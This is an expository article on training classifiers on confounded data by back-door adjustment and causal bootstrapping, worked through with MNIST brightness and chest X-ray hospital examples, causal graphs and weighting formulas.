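# Reweighting confounded training data by back-door adjustment

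## Background: classifiers, confounders and causal graphs

Reweighting by back-door adjustment is a way of training a classifier on data that contain a misleading pattern. A classifier is a program that takes measurements of something, such as an image or a voice recording, and predicts which category it belongs to. It learns its rule from examples whose category people already know. When a third factor influences both the category and the measurements, the classifier can learn to recognise that factor instead of the category. The method gives more weight to training examples that run against the pattern and less to those that follow it, until the factor and the category are no longer associated in the weighted data. This requires a record of the factor for every training example and an assumption about what causes what, which users draw as a diagram of arrows.

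Little and Badawy (2020), in *Causal bootstrapping*, built a small example of the problem from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept only the 2s and the 6s, in equal numbers. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with grey values from 0 to 255. They brightened 95% of the 2s and 5% of the 6s by adding 100 to every pixel, capped at 255, which turned the black background grey. The task was to tell the two digits apart. A program can do that from the shape of the pen stroke, but it can also be right 95% of the time by labelling every bright image "2" and every dark one "6".

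### Labels, features and the decision boundary

In machine learning terms, the digit is the label, Y, and the 784 pixel values are the features, X. Brightness is a third variable, U. The classifier doesn't receive U as a separate input, but it can work out the brightness from the pixels.

Training means adjusting the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels of the training examples as closely as possible. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The trained classifier divides this space into a region where it labels images "2" and a region where it labels them "6", separated by a surface called the decision boundary. If the 784 axes are reduced to two, with brightness running upwards and some measure of the stroke's shape running sideways, a horizontal boundary sorts the images by brightness and a vertical one sorts them by shape. Training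 finds the boundary that makes the fewest or smallest errors. This boundary is often slanted, so it uses both features, and nothing in the procedure favours shape. *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2016) describes an early self-driving system trained on roads with a prominent ditch alongside. The ditch came to dominate the model, which then performed poorly on roads without one.

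Counts make the digit case concrete. Among 1,000 images brightened at Little and Badawy's rates, one would expect:

| Digit | Bright images | Dark images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 475 | 25 |
| 6 | 25 | 475 |

A conditional probability is the share of cases with one property that also have another. The probability that an image is bright, given that it shows a 2, is 475 out of 500, or 95%. The probability that it shows a 2, given that it is bright, is also 475 out of 500, but only because the table is symmetrical. In most data the two probabilities differ, sometimes by a lot. The expression p(x|y) extends the idea to whole images. It is the distribution of the features x among the examples with label y. For the label "2", that is a distribution of mostly bright images. Statisticians call this distribution observational because it describes the 2s as they were found in the data.

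The dark 2s and bright 6s, fifty images in all, break the pattern in the table. A brightness rule and a perfect shape rule would give different answers only on these images, so a classifier that uses only brightness could get all fifty wrong and still get the other 950 right.

### The hospital in the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied chest X-rays in which a correlation between hospital and pneumonia label arose without being engineered. They collected films from three American hospital systems and trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on pooled films from two of them, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. Many of the Mount Sinai films showed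 inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled that hospital's reports also applied a looser standard. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia films in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai.

The researchers scored their models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The trained network reached 0.931 on new films from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on films from a third system, in Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone, both well below the 0.931 for the two hospitals pooled. Zech and colleagues think this is probably because the network could use the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals when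 their films were pooled.

The X-rays contained enough information for the first network to tell the hospitals apart. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

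Comparing hospitals leaves room for other explanations, since Indiana differed from the training sites in many ways. So Zech and colleagues also built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is much better evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital as a cue, although the Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia films, so its scores are rough. The researchers concluded only that the predictions did not rest "exclusively" on signs of disease, which is a narrower claim than people sometimes report, and a score of 0.641 is still better than guessing.

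The same difficulty arises within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common among patients X-rayed on the wards than among those X-rayed in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), and a network could tell the two departments' X-rays apart without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and they noticed the features that identified each department when they went through images by hand.

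### Why accuracy on a test set stays high

The usual check on a classifier is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part set aside. This catches overfitting, where a program has in effect memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. It does not detect a classifier's reliance on brightness, because a random split of the digit images puts the same 95% and 5% into both parts, so the brightness rule is also right on 95% of the images set aside. Zech and colleagues tested only on films from patients who were not in the training data, and their pooled score was still inflated.

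A test set in which U and Y are related differently than in training exposes the rule. On a *confounded* test set, where the relation is the same as in training, the brightness rule scores 95%. On an *unconfounded* one, where each image is brightened with probability 0.5 regardless of its digit, it scores 50%. On a *reversed* one, where 5% of the 2s and 95% of the 6s are bright, it scores 5%. A real classifier usually learns something about shape as well, so its accuracy falls less. One that Little and Badawy trained on their confounded digits scored 96% on a confounded test set and 58% on an unconfounded one.

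Landeiro and Culotta concede that a confounder should do little harm to predictions so long as its influence stays the same between training and use. If every future 2 will come from the same source under the same lamp, brightness is a good clue, and discarding it reduces accuracy. But they object that such correlations tend to shift. One of their tasks was to predict from the text of floor speeches whether a Canadian member of parliament was a Liberal or a Conservative. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th, so an election had reversed the correlation between party and being in government between the training and test data. A classifier trained on the earlier speeches may have learned how a governing party talks, in which case it will label later Conservatives as Liberals.

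### Causes, arrows and experiments

Brightness and the digit are associated in the table because knowing one changes the probability of the other. Causation is a stronger relation. If Y causes X, changing Y would change X. Turning up the lamp on a 6 does not make it a 2, but we cannot learn this from the table of counts. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of symptoms and diseases. Even if we knew exactly how often they occur together, we could not tell from that whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. We also need a causal assumption from outside the data, and more data of the same kind cannot replace it.

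A causal graph is a way of writing such assumptions down. It consists of variables and arrows, without loops, and each arrow means that one variable directly influences another. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first ones in the 1920s. For the digits, imagine that the images come from two scanning stations, one with a bright lamp and one with a dim lamp, and that the post happens to bring mostly 2s to the bright station and mostly 6s to the dim one. The graph then has three arrows:

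- U → Y: the station influences which digit an image is likely to show.
- U → X: the station's lamp influences the pixel values.
- Y → X: the digit influences the pixel values, through the shape of the stroke.

This is the basic graph of the subject. In the hospital case, U is the hospital, Y is pneumonia and X is the film. The third arrow runs from label to features, as pneumonia produces shadows on the film, so a classifier that predicts Y from X predicts a cause from its effect.

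A variable in the position of U is a confounder. It influences both the label Y and the features X, which creates an association between them that the label does not cause, called the spurious relation. In the graph, this association follows the path from Y backwards along the arrow to U and then forwards to X. This is a back-door path because it leaves Y through an arrow that points into Y. The back-door criterion tests which recorded variables suffice to block all such paths.

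The missing arrows in a causal graph matter most because, as Pearl points out, drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be weak or zero, while leaving one out means assuming there is none. The digit graph has no arrow from Y to U, so it is only correct if nobody adjusts the lamp after looking at the digit. If an operator turned the lamp up for 2s, the graph would be wrong, but the table of counts could be identical. The images hardly help to detect this error, as Little and Badawy's own simulation shows. For convenience, it drew the digit first and the brightness second, relying on the fact that the same probabilities can be written in either order.

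An experiment would remove the tie between station and digit. Someone tosses a coin to decide whether a writer produces a 2 or a 6, then sends the sheet to a station without regard to what is on it. The station no longer affects the digit. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, describes setting a variable in this sense as lifting it out of the mechanism that used to determine it while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, this means erasing the arrow from U to Y and keeping the other two.

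Often no one can run a randomized experiment. In Pearl's opening example, which he takes from the statistician William Cochran, the question is how soil fumigants affect oat yields, but the farmers insist on choosing which plots to treat, and they choose based on how bad the eelworms were the year before. The obstacle is more obvious with pneumonia, because no hospital will assign the disease at random. Reweighting aims to make the observed data resemble the data from such an experiment.

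### Where the method comes from

Survey statisticians were weighting data before machine learning existed. Hansen and Hurwitz in 1943 and Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 showed that, when some people are more likely to be sampled than others, estimates can still be unbiased if each person is weighted by the inverse of their selection probability (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023, *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*). Epidemiologists, notably Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, applied the idea to the probability of receiving a treatment, which researchers must estimate from the study itself because no survey plan specifies it. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* gives the example of a population in which men both smoke more and die sooner. Researchers can give extra weight to women who smoke and men who do not,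 so that smokers and non-smokers have a similar mix of the sexes. In the 1990s, Pearl added the back-door criterion, which identifies from the causal graph what to adjust for. Landeiro and Culotta used his adjustment in 2016 to make text classifiers more robust, and believed they were the first to do so. They adjust when the classifier makes a prediction and leave the training examples unweighted. They do not interpret the result causally, since using a word does not cause anyone to have a label. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) extends their approach to clinical notes from two institutions, with the institution as the confounder. Causal bootstrapping, which Little and Badawy first proposed in 2019, instead uses weights derived from the causal graph to draw a new training set from the old one, and any standard classifier can then train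 on it without modification.

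## What setting the label by experiment means, and which graphs allow the adjustment

Reweighting is meant to make observed data resemble data from an experiment, so we need to define that experiment exactly. In it, someone sets the label to y instead of observing it, which is written with the do-operator as do(y). The resulting distribution of features, p(x|do(y)), is called interventional. For the label 2, we get the observational distribution p(x|y) by keeping only the images that show a 2. To get p(x|do(y)), we have every writer produce a 2 and let each sheet go to whichever scanning station it would have gone to anyway. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, describe this as the difference between changing a system and narrowing our focus to some of its cases.

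The two distributions are easiest to compare on a feature with only two values. Take one pixel near the bottom left of the image, where the base of a 2 often runs, and call it lit if its grey value is above 150. Brightening pushes some faint stroke edges over that line. Suppose the pixel is lit in these shares of the 1,000 digit images (the numbers are invented):

| Digit | Lit among bright images | Lit among dark images |
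| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 380 of 475 (80%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| 6 | 10 of 25 (40%) | 95 of 475 (20%) |

Overall, the pixel is lit in 78% of the 2s (390 of 500) and 21% of the 6s (105 of 500), a gap of 57 percentage points. The gap is only 40 points among bright images and 20 among dark ones. The overall gap is larger because most 2s are bright and most 6s are dark.

### Deriving the adjustment formula

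In the basic graph, setting the digit erases the arrow from U to Y. Write q for probabilities in the experiment and p for probabilities in the data we have. The derivation, which follows Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, takes five steps:

1. **p(x|do(y)) = q(x|y).** This is the definition. Once nothing else influences the label, examples that have label y show what setting it to y does.
2. **q(x|y) = Σᵤ q(x|y,u) q(u|y).** This is the law of total probability: split the examples by the value of U, then average. It needs no causal premise.
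3. **q(u|y) = q(u).** With the arrow from U to Y gone, the digit carries no information about the station. The premise is that nothing else ties the two together.
4. **q(u) = p(u).** Setting the digit does not change how many sheets go to each station. The premise is that Y has no influence on U.
5. **q(x|y,u) = p(x|y,u).** A 2 scanned under the bright lamp looks the same whether the writer chose the digit or was told to write it. The premises are that U covers everything that influences both digit and pixels, and that the instruction has no side effects, such as neater handwriting.

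Together these steps give the adjustment formula:

p(x|do(y)) = Σᵤ p(x|y,u) p(u)

Everything on the right can be estimated from observed data, provided that every label occurs at every value of U. The law of total probability gives a nearly identical expression for the observational distribution:

p(x|y) = Σᵤ p(x|y,u) p(u|y)

The two formulas differ only in the mix of U they average over. Among the observed 2s, 95% are bright, so p(x|y) gives the bright 2s a weight of 0.95. Among all images, 50% are bright, so the adjustment formula gives them a weight of 0.5. The pixel is then lit in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% of 2s and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30% of 6s. The gap shrinks from 57 percentage points to 30. In data from a real experiment, p(u|y) and p(u) would already be equal, so the adjustment would change nothing. Causal bootstrapping turns the formula into a weight for each training example.

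### The back-door criterion

Most graphs have more than three variables, and some of those variables will be missing from the records. Pearl's back-door criterion identifies which sets of recorded variables can stand in for U in the formula. A set S satisfies it for the effect of Y on X if:

- no variable in S is a descendant of Y, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from Y to it; and
- S blocks every path between Y and X that contains an arrow into Y.

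A path here is any route through the graph, whichever way its arrows point. A variable is a collider on a path if two of the path's arrows point into it. S blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider such that S contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants. Pearl proved that the adjustment formula holds with S in place of U if S meets both conditions of the back-door criterion.

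Adjusting for a collider can create an association between unrelated variables. Suppose a clerk puts a sheet in a special drawer if it shows a 2 or if the lamp was bright. Even if digit and lamp are unrelated in the post as a whole, they are associated among the sheets in the drawer, because every 6 there was lit by a bright lamp. Adding every recorded variable to S is therefore unsafe, since some of them may be colliders.

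The parents of Y, meaning the variables with arrows directly into Y, always satisfy the criterion. Every back-door path enters Y through a parent, and that parent cannot be a collider on the path because its arrow points to Y. Pearl's criterion is sufficient for adjustment but not necessary, so adjusting for a set that fails it occasionally still gives the right answer. *A Complete Generalized Adjustment Criterion* (2015) credits Shpitser and colleagues with a 2010 version that is both sufficient and necessary.

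### One table read under three graphs

The same 1,000 images could have come about in at least three ways, and the formula is only fully right for one of them.

**The station influences the digit (confounder graph).** In this basic graph, the only back-door path is Y ← U → X, and adjusting for U blocks it. The adjustment gives 60% and 30%, the same shares an experiment would produce.

**The digit influences the lamp (mediator graph).** Here the operator usually turns the lamp up for a 2. The arrow now runs from the digit Y to the lamp U, so U is a mediator, meaning that part of Y's effect on X passes through it. No arrow points into Y, so setting the digit removes no arrows and p(x|do(y)) equals p(x|y). If we told a writer to produce a 2, the operator would probably turn up the lamp, and the pixel would be lit 78% of the time. The whole gap of 57 points is an effect of the digit. U fails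 the back-door criterion because it is a descendant of Y. Adjusting for it anyway gives 60% and 30%, which leaves out 27 points of the real effect.

Medical statistics has a well-known version of this error. *Causal inference* describes a textbook example in which a drug appears to reduce survival among all patients but improves it within each of two groups. If the groups are men and women, the results within the groups are correct. The textbook then uses the same figures but groups patients by whether their blood pressure was high or low after treatment. Since the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, the correct result is then the one for all patients.

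The person training a classifier may still want to remove the operator's habit, because the next operator may not share it. The formula then describes an experiment in which someone sets the digit and the lamp independently of each other. That can be a sensible target, but it is not p(x|do(y)). Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, leave the analyst to judge from the intended use which associations count as spurious.

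**Digit and lamp are associated only because of how the data were collected (selection graph).** In the mail as a whole, the digit is unrelated to the lamp, but whoever assembled the dataset kept most of the bright 2s and dark 6s and discarded most of the rest. Digit and lamp both affect inclusion in the dataset, so inclusion is a collider, and we see only the included images. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating become associated in the sample.

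Adjusting removes this association. Inclusion depended only on digit and lamp, so the bright 2s in the dataset look like bright 2s in general, and p(x|y,u) is correct. But the formula uses the sample's p(u). If only one image in five was bright in the full post, an experiment there would give 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48% for 2s and 24% for 6s.

| Graph | Lit if the digit is set to 2 | Lit if the digit is set to 6 | Result of adjusting for U |
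| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounder | 60% | 30% | 60% and 30%: correct |
| Mediator | 78% | 21% | 60% and 30%: part of the effect is lost |
| Selection, one in five bright in the full post | 48% | 24% | 60% and 30%: correct only for the sample's mix of lamps |

Outside data can supply the missing p(u). *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases* (Correa, Tian and Bareinboim) extends back-door adjustment to data with both confounding and selection bias, using sources free of selection, such as a census. Such a source may not exist, and users may not realise they need one. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) warn in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that selection bias can rarely be detected in a study and that randomising does not remove it.

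Adjusting for U also fails if inclusion in the dataset depends on the features themselves. In *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), Castro, Walker and Glocker discuss skin images labelled by biopsy. Doctors order a biopsy only if the lesion looks suspicious, so the benign lesions in such a dataset look more suspicious than benign lesions in general. This distorts p(x|y,u), and using a more accurate p(u) does not correct it.

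### Why the data cannot choose between the graphs

The confounder graph generates the station u first, then the digit y, then the pixels x, so the probability of any combination is p(u) p(y|u) p(x|y,u). The mediator graph generates the digit first, then the station, then the pixels, which gives p(y) p(u|y) p(x|y,u). These products are equal, so any probability table that fits one graph fits the other. The selection graph can also reproduce the table if images are kept and discarded at suitable rates.

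D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, built a teaching set around this difficulty. They simulated four datasets of 100 points, each with an exposure, an outcome and a third variable, which here correspond to Y, X and U. In all four, a straight line fitted to exposure and outcome has a slope of 1, and the exposure's correlation with the third variable is 0.7. The correct answers differ because the graphs differ:

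| Role of the third variable | True total effect | Estimate without adjusting | Estimate after adjusting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounder | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mediator | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Common effect of exposure and outcome | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Common effect of two unrecorded causes, one of the exposure and one of the outcome | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

Knowing the order of events helps, because a variable whose value was fixed before the exposure cannot be a mediator or an effect of the outcome. When D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues adjusted only for values measured before the exposure, they got the correct answer in every dataset except the last, where the estimate stayed at 0.88. They add that many researchers consider the strict form of that last structure very rare in practice. For the digits, knowing whether the lamp was set before anyone looked at the sheet would be enough.

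This ambiguity also affects the experiments used to test causal bootstrapping. Little and Badawy present all three of their examples as confounding, but each fits a different graph. For a simulated dataset with two numerical features, they drew U first and then Y given U, as the confounder graph requires. Their digit images follow the mediator graph if taken literally, because they drew the digit before the brightness. Their third example uses voice recordings from three laboratories of people with and without Parkinson's disease. It involves selection, because they strengthened the confounding by resampling the recordings so that the laboratories contributed 5%, 5% and 90% of the healthy examples and 90%, 5% and 5% of the Parkinson's examples.

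In *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (2021), Gowda, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on deep neural networks. They likewise drew the label first and then the confounder given the label. In some of their datasets, the confounder was whether they had rotated the image by 90 degrees.

The tests can show whether resampling stops a classifier from relying on U, which is a fair question under any of the graphs, and none of this makes their accuracy figures wrong. But a user with real data can't use the tests to check whether their graph is right, because the simulated data would look the same either way. The Parkinson's test also doesn't check the use of p(u), because in its unconfounded test set the laboratories contribute 47.5%, 5% and 47.5% of the examples for each label, the same as their overall shares in the confounded training data.

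### When the features cause the label

All three graphs have an arrow from Y to X, so the classifier predicts a cause from its effect. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls this anticausal prediction, and calls predicting an effect from its cause causal prediction. In the paper's example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image. Diagnosis from a scan is usually anticausal too.

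If the arrow runs from X to Y instead, the method loses its causal justification. One of Veitch and colleagues' examples is predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will get from its text. Readers vote after seeing the text, so adding fifty votes to a review would not change what it says. Pearl notes that an intervention changes only the descendants of the variable it sets, and here X is not a descendant of Y. So p(x|do(y)) equals p(x) for every y, and a model could not learn to predict the label from X using data in which the label had been set by experiment.

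The back-door criterion leads to the same conclusion. The direct link Y ← X is now a path with an arrow into Y, and no variable lies between X and Y to block it. One can still compute the weights, and they still remove the association between U and Y from the training set. But the result no longer corresponds to any experiment on the label, so users need some other reason to want it.

Veitch and colleagues show that the causal direction also determines which condition a classifier should meet to avoid relying on U. If the label causes the features, its predictions should be unrelated to U among examples with the same label. If the features cause the label and the association comes from a common cause, its predictions should be unrelated to U overall. A classifier generally can't meet both conditions, and imposing the wrong one may leave it relying on U or discard useful information.

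Castro and colleagues offer a practical test for whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label, which is to ask if the label would have been different had someone digitally edited the image before it was labelled. A biopsy result would not, so the disease it records can count as a cause of the image. A dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" from looking at the image might well change, and so would a tumour outline that a radiologist draws on a scan. The same collection of skin images can therefore have either causal direction, depending on which label the researchers use.

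Labels taken from radiology reports, such as the Mount Sinai pneumonia labels, are harder to place in the graph because the radiologist has looked at the film and may also have seen blood tests. One can still defend an arrow from label to film by treating the report as a record of the underlying disease, but this argument is weaker than it is for a biopsy. It is weaker still if hospitals differ in how readily their reports lead to a pneumonia label, as they did in the Mount Sinai study.

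### How much of the graph users need to know

People rarely know the causal graph behind a real dataset, which Little and Badawy list as a limitation of their method. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, says that the complete graph is often unknown when there are many variables, and that statistical analysis cannot in general distinguish confounders from mediators.

The usual reply is that the formula needs only one admissible set, meaning a set that satisfies the back-door criterion, so large parts of the graph can stay unknown. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate this with a drug study that did not record the patients' socioeconomic status. Status influences both who takes the drug and weight, which affects recovery. Weight was recorded, and since it lies on the only back-door path, adjusting for it is enough. Similarly, suppose the region a sheet comes from influences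 both which digit is on it and which lamp it is under. If region affects the pixels only through the lamp, adjusting for the lamp is enough, even if nobody recorded the region.

VanderWeele's rule requires less knowledge than the full criterion. The rule is to adjust for every variable that precedes the exposure and is a cause of the exposure, the outcome, or both. If any subset of the recorded variables is sufficient, the set chosen by this rule is sufficient too. For a classifier, we ask whether each recorded variable helped determine the label or the features, and we don't need to work out how the variables influence one another.

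He adds two qualifications. A variable that influences the label and is connected to the features only through the label should be left out, because adjusting for it can amplify the bias from an unrecorded confounder. A stand-in for an unrecorded common cause should usually be included, although it is not guaranteed to help.

I find this reply convincing as far as the size of the graph is concerned.

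Someone still has to judge from outside knowledge that U came before the label and that no important common cause is missing. The data offer one partial check. If two recorded sets are both admissible, adjusting for either must give the same p(x|do(y)). Someone who had recorded both region and lamp could compute the 60% and 30% twice, once adjusting for each, and a clear disagreement would mean that the graph is wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both sets could miss the same confounder.

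## The weighting formula, derived and worked through

The adjustment formula contains p(x|y,u), the distribution of the features for each combination of label and confounder. For a single pixel, this is one percentage per combination. For a whole image, it is a distribution over every possible arrangement of 784 grey values, and the 1,000 digits include only 25 dark 2s to estimate it from. Reweighting avoids this estimate by keeping the collected images as they are and changing how much each one counts, which requires only p(y|u), the probability of the label given the confounder.

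### From the adjustment formula to a weight

By the definition of conditional probability, p(x,y,u) = p(x|y,u) p(y|u) p(u). Dividing both sides by p(y|u) gives

p(x|y,u) p(u) = p(x,y,u) / p(y|u)

The left side is the term that the adjustment formula adds up over u, so

p(x|do(y)) = Σᵤ p(x,y,u) / p(y|u)

The features now appear only in p(x,y,u), and the training data are already a sample from that distribution. With N examples, the simplest estimate gives each of them a probability of 1/N. Example n, with label yₙ and confounder value uₙ, then gets the weight

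wₙ = 1 / (N p(y|uₙ)) if yₙ = y, and wₙ = 0 otherwise

Here y is the label set in the imagined experiment. Little and Badawy obtain the same weights through a longer derivation that uses kernel density estimates.

An example therefore gets a larger weight if its label is unusual among examples with the same confounder value. Of the bright images, 95% show a 2, so each bright 2 gets a weight of 1/(1,000 × 0.95), or about 0.00105. Only 5% of the dark images show a 2, so each dark 2 gets 1/(1,000 × 0.05) = 0.02, which is 19 times as much. The 6s get zero. Estimating p(x|do(6)) requires a second set of weights, in which the 2s get zero, the bright 6s get 0.02 and the dark 6s get 0.00105.

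Real data can be more lopsided. In the chest X-ray study, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. With the hospital as U, an NIH film with pneumonia would weigh 28.5 times as much as a Mount Sinai film with pneumonia. Among films without pneumonia, a Mount Sinai film would weigh 1.5 times as much as an NIH one.

### Checking the sum, and the link to inverse probability weighting

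The weights for one label approximate a probability distribution, so they should add up to one. For the 2s, the 475 bright images contribute 0.5 and the 25 dark ones contribute 0.5. When p(y|u) comes from counts in the same data, the sum is exactly one if the label occurs at every value of U, and less than one otherwise. Without the 25 dark 2s in the dataset, the weights of the remaining 2s would add up to only 0.51. The missing 0.49 is the share of dark images in the remaining data, none of which are 2s.

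If p(y|u) comes from prior knowledge or a fitted model, the weights add up to 1 only on average. Suppose the true rate of 2s among dark images is 5%, but a sample with 500 dark images contains 30 dark 2s. The weights then add up to 1.1 if they use the true rate, and to 1 if they use the 6% rate counted in the sample.

A sum far from one suggests a mistake, but incorrect weights can still add up to one, as they do if every 2 gets a weight of 1/500 regardless of brightness. A stricter test is to add up the weights separately for each value of U and compare each total with that value's share of the whole dataset. The correct weights give 0.5 for bright and 0.5 for dark, matching the dataset, while equal weights give 0.95 and 0.05.

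The same weights give the average of any feature under the experiment:

E[X|do(y)] ≈ Σₙ wₙ xₙ = (1/N) Σₙ xₙ / p(y|uₙ), where the last sum covers only examples with label y

As Little and Badawy point out, this is the classical inverse probability weighting estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate the average outcome under a treatment. If the pixel near the bottom left counts as 1 when lit and 0 when not, the 380 lit bright 2s contribute 0.4 and the 10 lit dark 2s contribute 0.2, which makes 60%. The 6s come to 30%. Both figures match those from the adjustment formula. In a treatment study, the difference of 30 percentage points would be the average treatment effect, and the analysis could stop there. Training a classifier also requires information about how the pixels vary together, so causal bootstrapping keeps the weighted images instead of reducing them to an average.

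*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* describes two standard versions of the estimator. The Horvitz–Thompson version divides the weighted total by the known number of examples, and the Hájek version divides it by the sum of the inverse probabilities. In the sample with 30 dark 2s, suppose the pixel is lit in 12. With the true rate of 5%, Horvitz–Thompson gives 64% and Hájek gives 58%. With the counted rate of 6%, both give 60%. Drawing images in proportion to their weights has the same effect as the Hájek division, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

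### One weight for the whole training set

The formula gives a separate distribution for each label, but a classifier needs examples of all labels in one dataset. Someone has to decide how common each label should be. The obvious choice is to keep the observed shares, p(y). Writing q again for probabilities in the experiment, the target is

q(x,y,u) = p(y) p(u) p(x|y,u) = [p(y) / p(y|u)] × p(x,y,u)

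So each example gets the single weight

W(y,u) = p(y) / p(y|u) = p(y) p(u) / p(y,u)

This weight equals N p(y) times the earlier weight, and it averages one over the dataset. In its second form, the numerator is how often a label and a confounder value would occur together if the two were independent, and the denominator is how often they occur together in the data.

Two properties follow directly:

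- Label and confounder are independent in the weighted data. Adding up q(x,y,u) over all x gives q(y,u) = W(y,u) p(y,u) = p(y) p(u). The overall shares of each label and of each confounder value also stay as they were.
- Within each combination, the features keep their distribution. Dividing gives q(x|y,u) = W(y,u) p(x,y,u) / (W(y,u) p(y,u)) = p(x|y,u). All dark 2s have the same weight, so if a third of them have a thin stroke, a third of their total weight still belongs to thin strokes.

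Putting the two together, q(x|y) = Σᵤ p(x|y,u) p(u), which is the adjustment formula.

Several groups use this weight but start from different assumptions. Jung, Tian and Bareinboim (2019), in *Estimating Causal Effects Using Weighting-Based Estimators*, start from the back-door criterion and show that the weighted data have the interventional distribution. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, start from the assumption that p(u|y) may change between datasets while p(y) and p(x|y,u) stay fixed, rather than from an experiment on the label. They aim for a distribution in which label and confounder are independent, so that in their example cows and penguins are equally likely to appear on grass or snow. In the graph in Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using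 Auxiliary Labels*, there is no arrow between Y and U. An unrecorded third variable, such as where the data come from, links them, as the region did for digit and lamp, and recording U is again enough.

### The 1,000 images with their weights

Half of the images show a 2 and half show a 6, so the numerator p(y) is 0.5 for every image.

| Combination | Images | Probability of this digit at this brightness | Weight per image | Total weight |
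| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bright 2 | 475 | 0.95 | 0.526 | 250 |
| Dark 2 | 25 | 0.05 | 10 | 250 |
| Bright 6 | 25 | 0.05 | 10 | 250 |
| Dark 6 | 475 | 0.95 | 0.526 | 250 |

After reweighting, the brightness rule is right for only 500 of the total weight of 1,000, no better than chance. The fifty exceptions carry half the total weight, which lowers the effective sample size.

The four totals are equal only because both digits and both brightness levels are equally common. Here is a less tidy dataset, with invented numbers, in which 38% of the images show a 2 and 20% are bright:

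| Combination | Images | Probability of this digit at this brightness | Weight per image | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bright 2 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 76 |
| Dark 2 | 200 | 0.25 | 1.52 | 304 |
| Bright 6 | 20 | 0.10 | 6.20 | 124 |
| Dark 6 | 600 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 496 |

Before weighting, 47% of the 2s and 3% of the 6s are bright. After weighting, 20% of each are bright, and the 2s still make up 38% of the total. Dark 2s get a larger weight than bright 2s, even though there are more of them, because the weight depends on how common the digit is among images of the same brightness, and 2s are less common among dark images than among bright ones.

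### Algorithm 1: drawing a new training set

Causal bootstrapping draws its new training set with replacement, so the same image can appear several times. Statisticians call this bootstrapping. Little and Badawy's Algorithm 1 takes N examples, each with its features, its label and the values of an admissible set of variables, which for the digits is just the brightness. It outputs N new pairs of features and label.

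1. Estimate p(y|u) from the data. The algorithm does this by estimating how common each combination of label and confounder is and dividing by how common that confounder value is. For the digits, counting is enough and gives the 0.95 and 0.05 used so far.
2. Go through the N original labels one at a time, treating each as the value that the experiment sets. The digit data produce 500 requests for a 2 and 500 requests for a 6.
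3. For each request, give every example with the requested label y a weight of 1/(N p(y|uᵢ)), where uᵢ is that example's confounder value, and give all others zero. Draw one example with probability proportional to its weight, and add its features to the new dataset with the label y.

To draw a 2, the algorithm picks one of the 475 bright 2s with probability one half and one of the 25 dark 2s with probability one half. This is equivalent to tossing a coin to choose the lamp and then picking at random among the 2s scanned under it. In general, the algorithm in effect draws a confounder value from p(u) and then an example from p(x|y,u), as the adjustment formula describes.

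All requests for the same label use the same weights, so Little and Badawy suggest handling them together by drawing N p(y) examples, rounded down, for each label. With the digits, that means 500 draws from the 2s and 500 from the 6s.

The new dataset does not record U, so nobody has to know the brightness setting or the hospital when the classifier makes a prediction.

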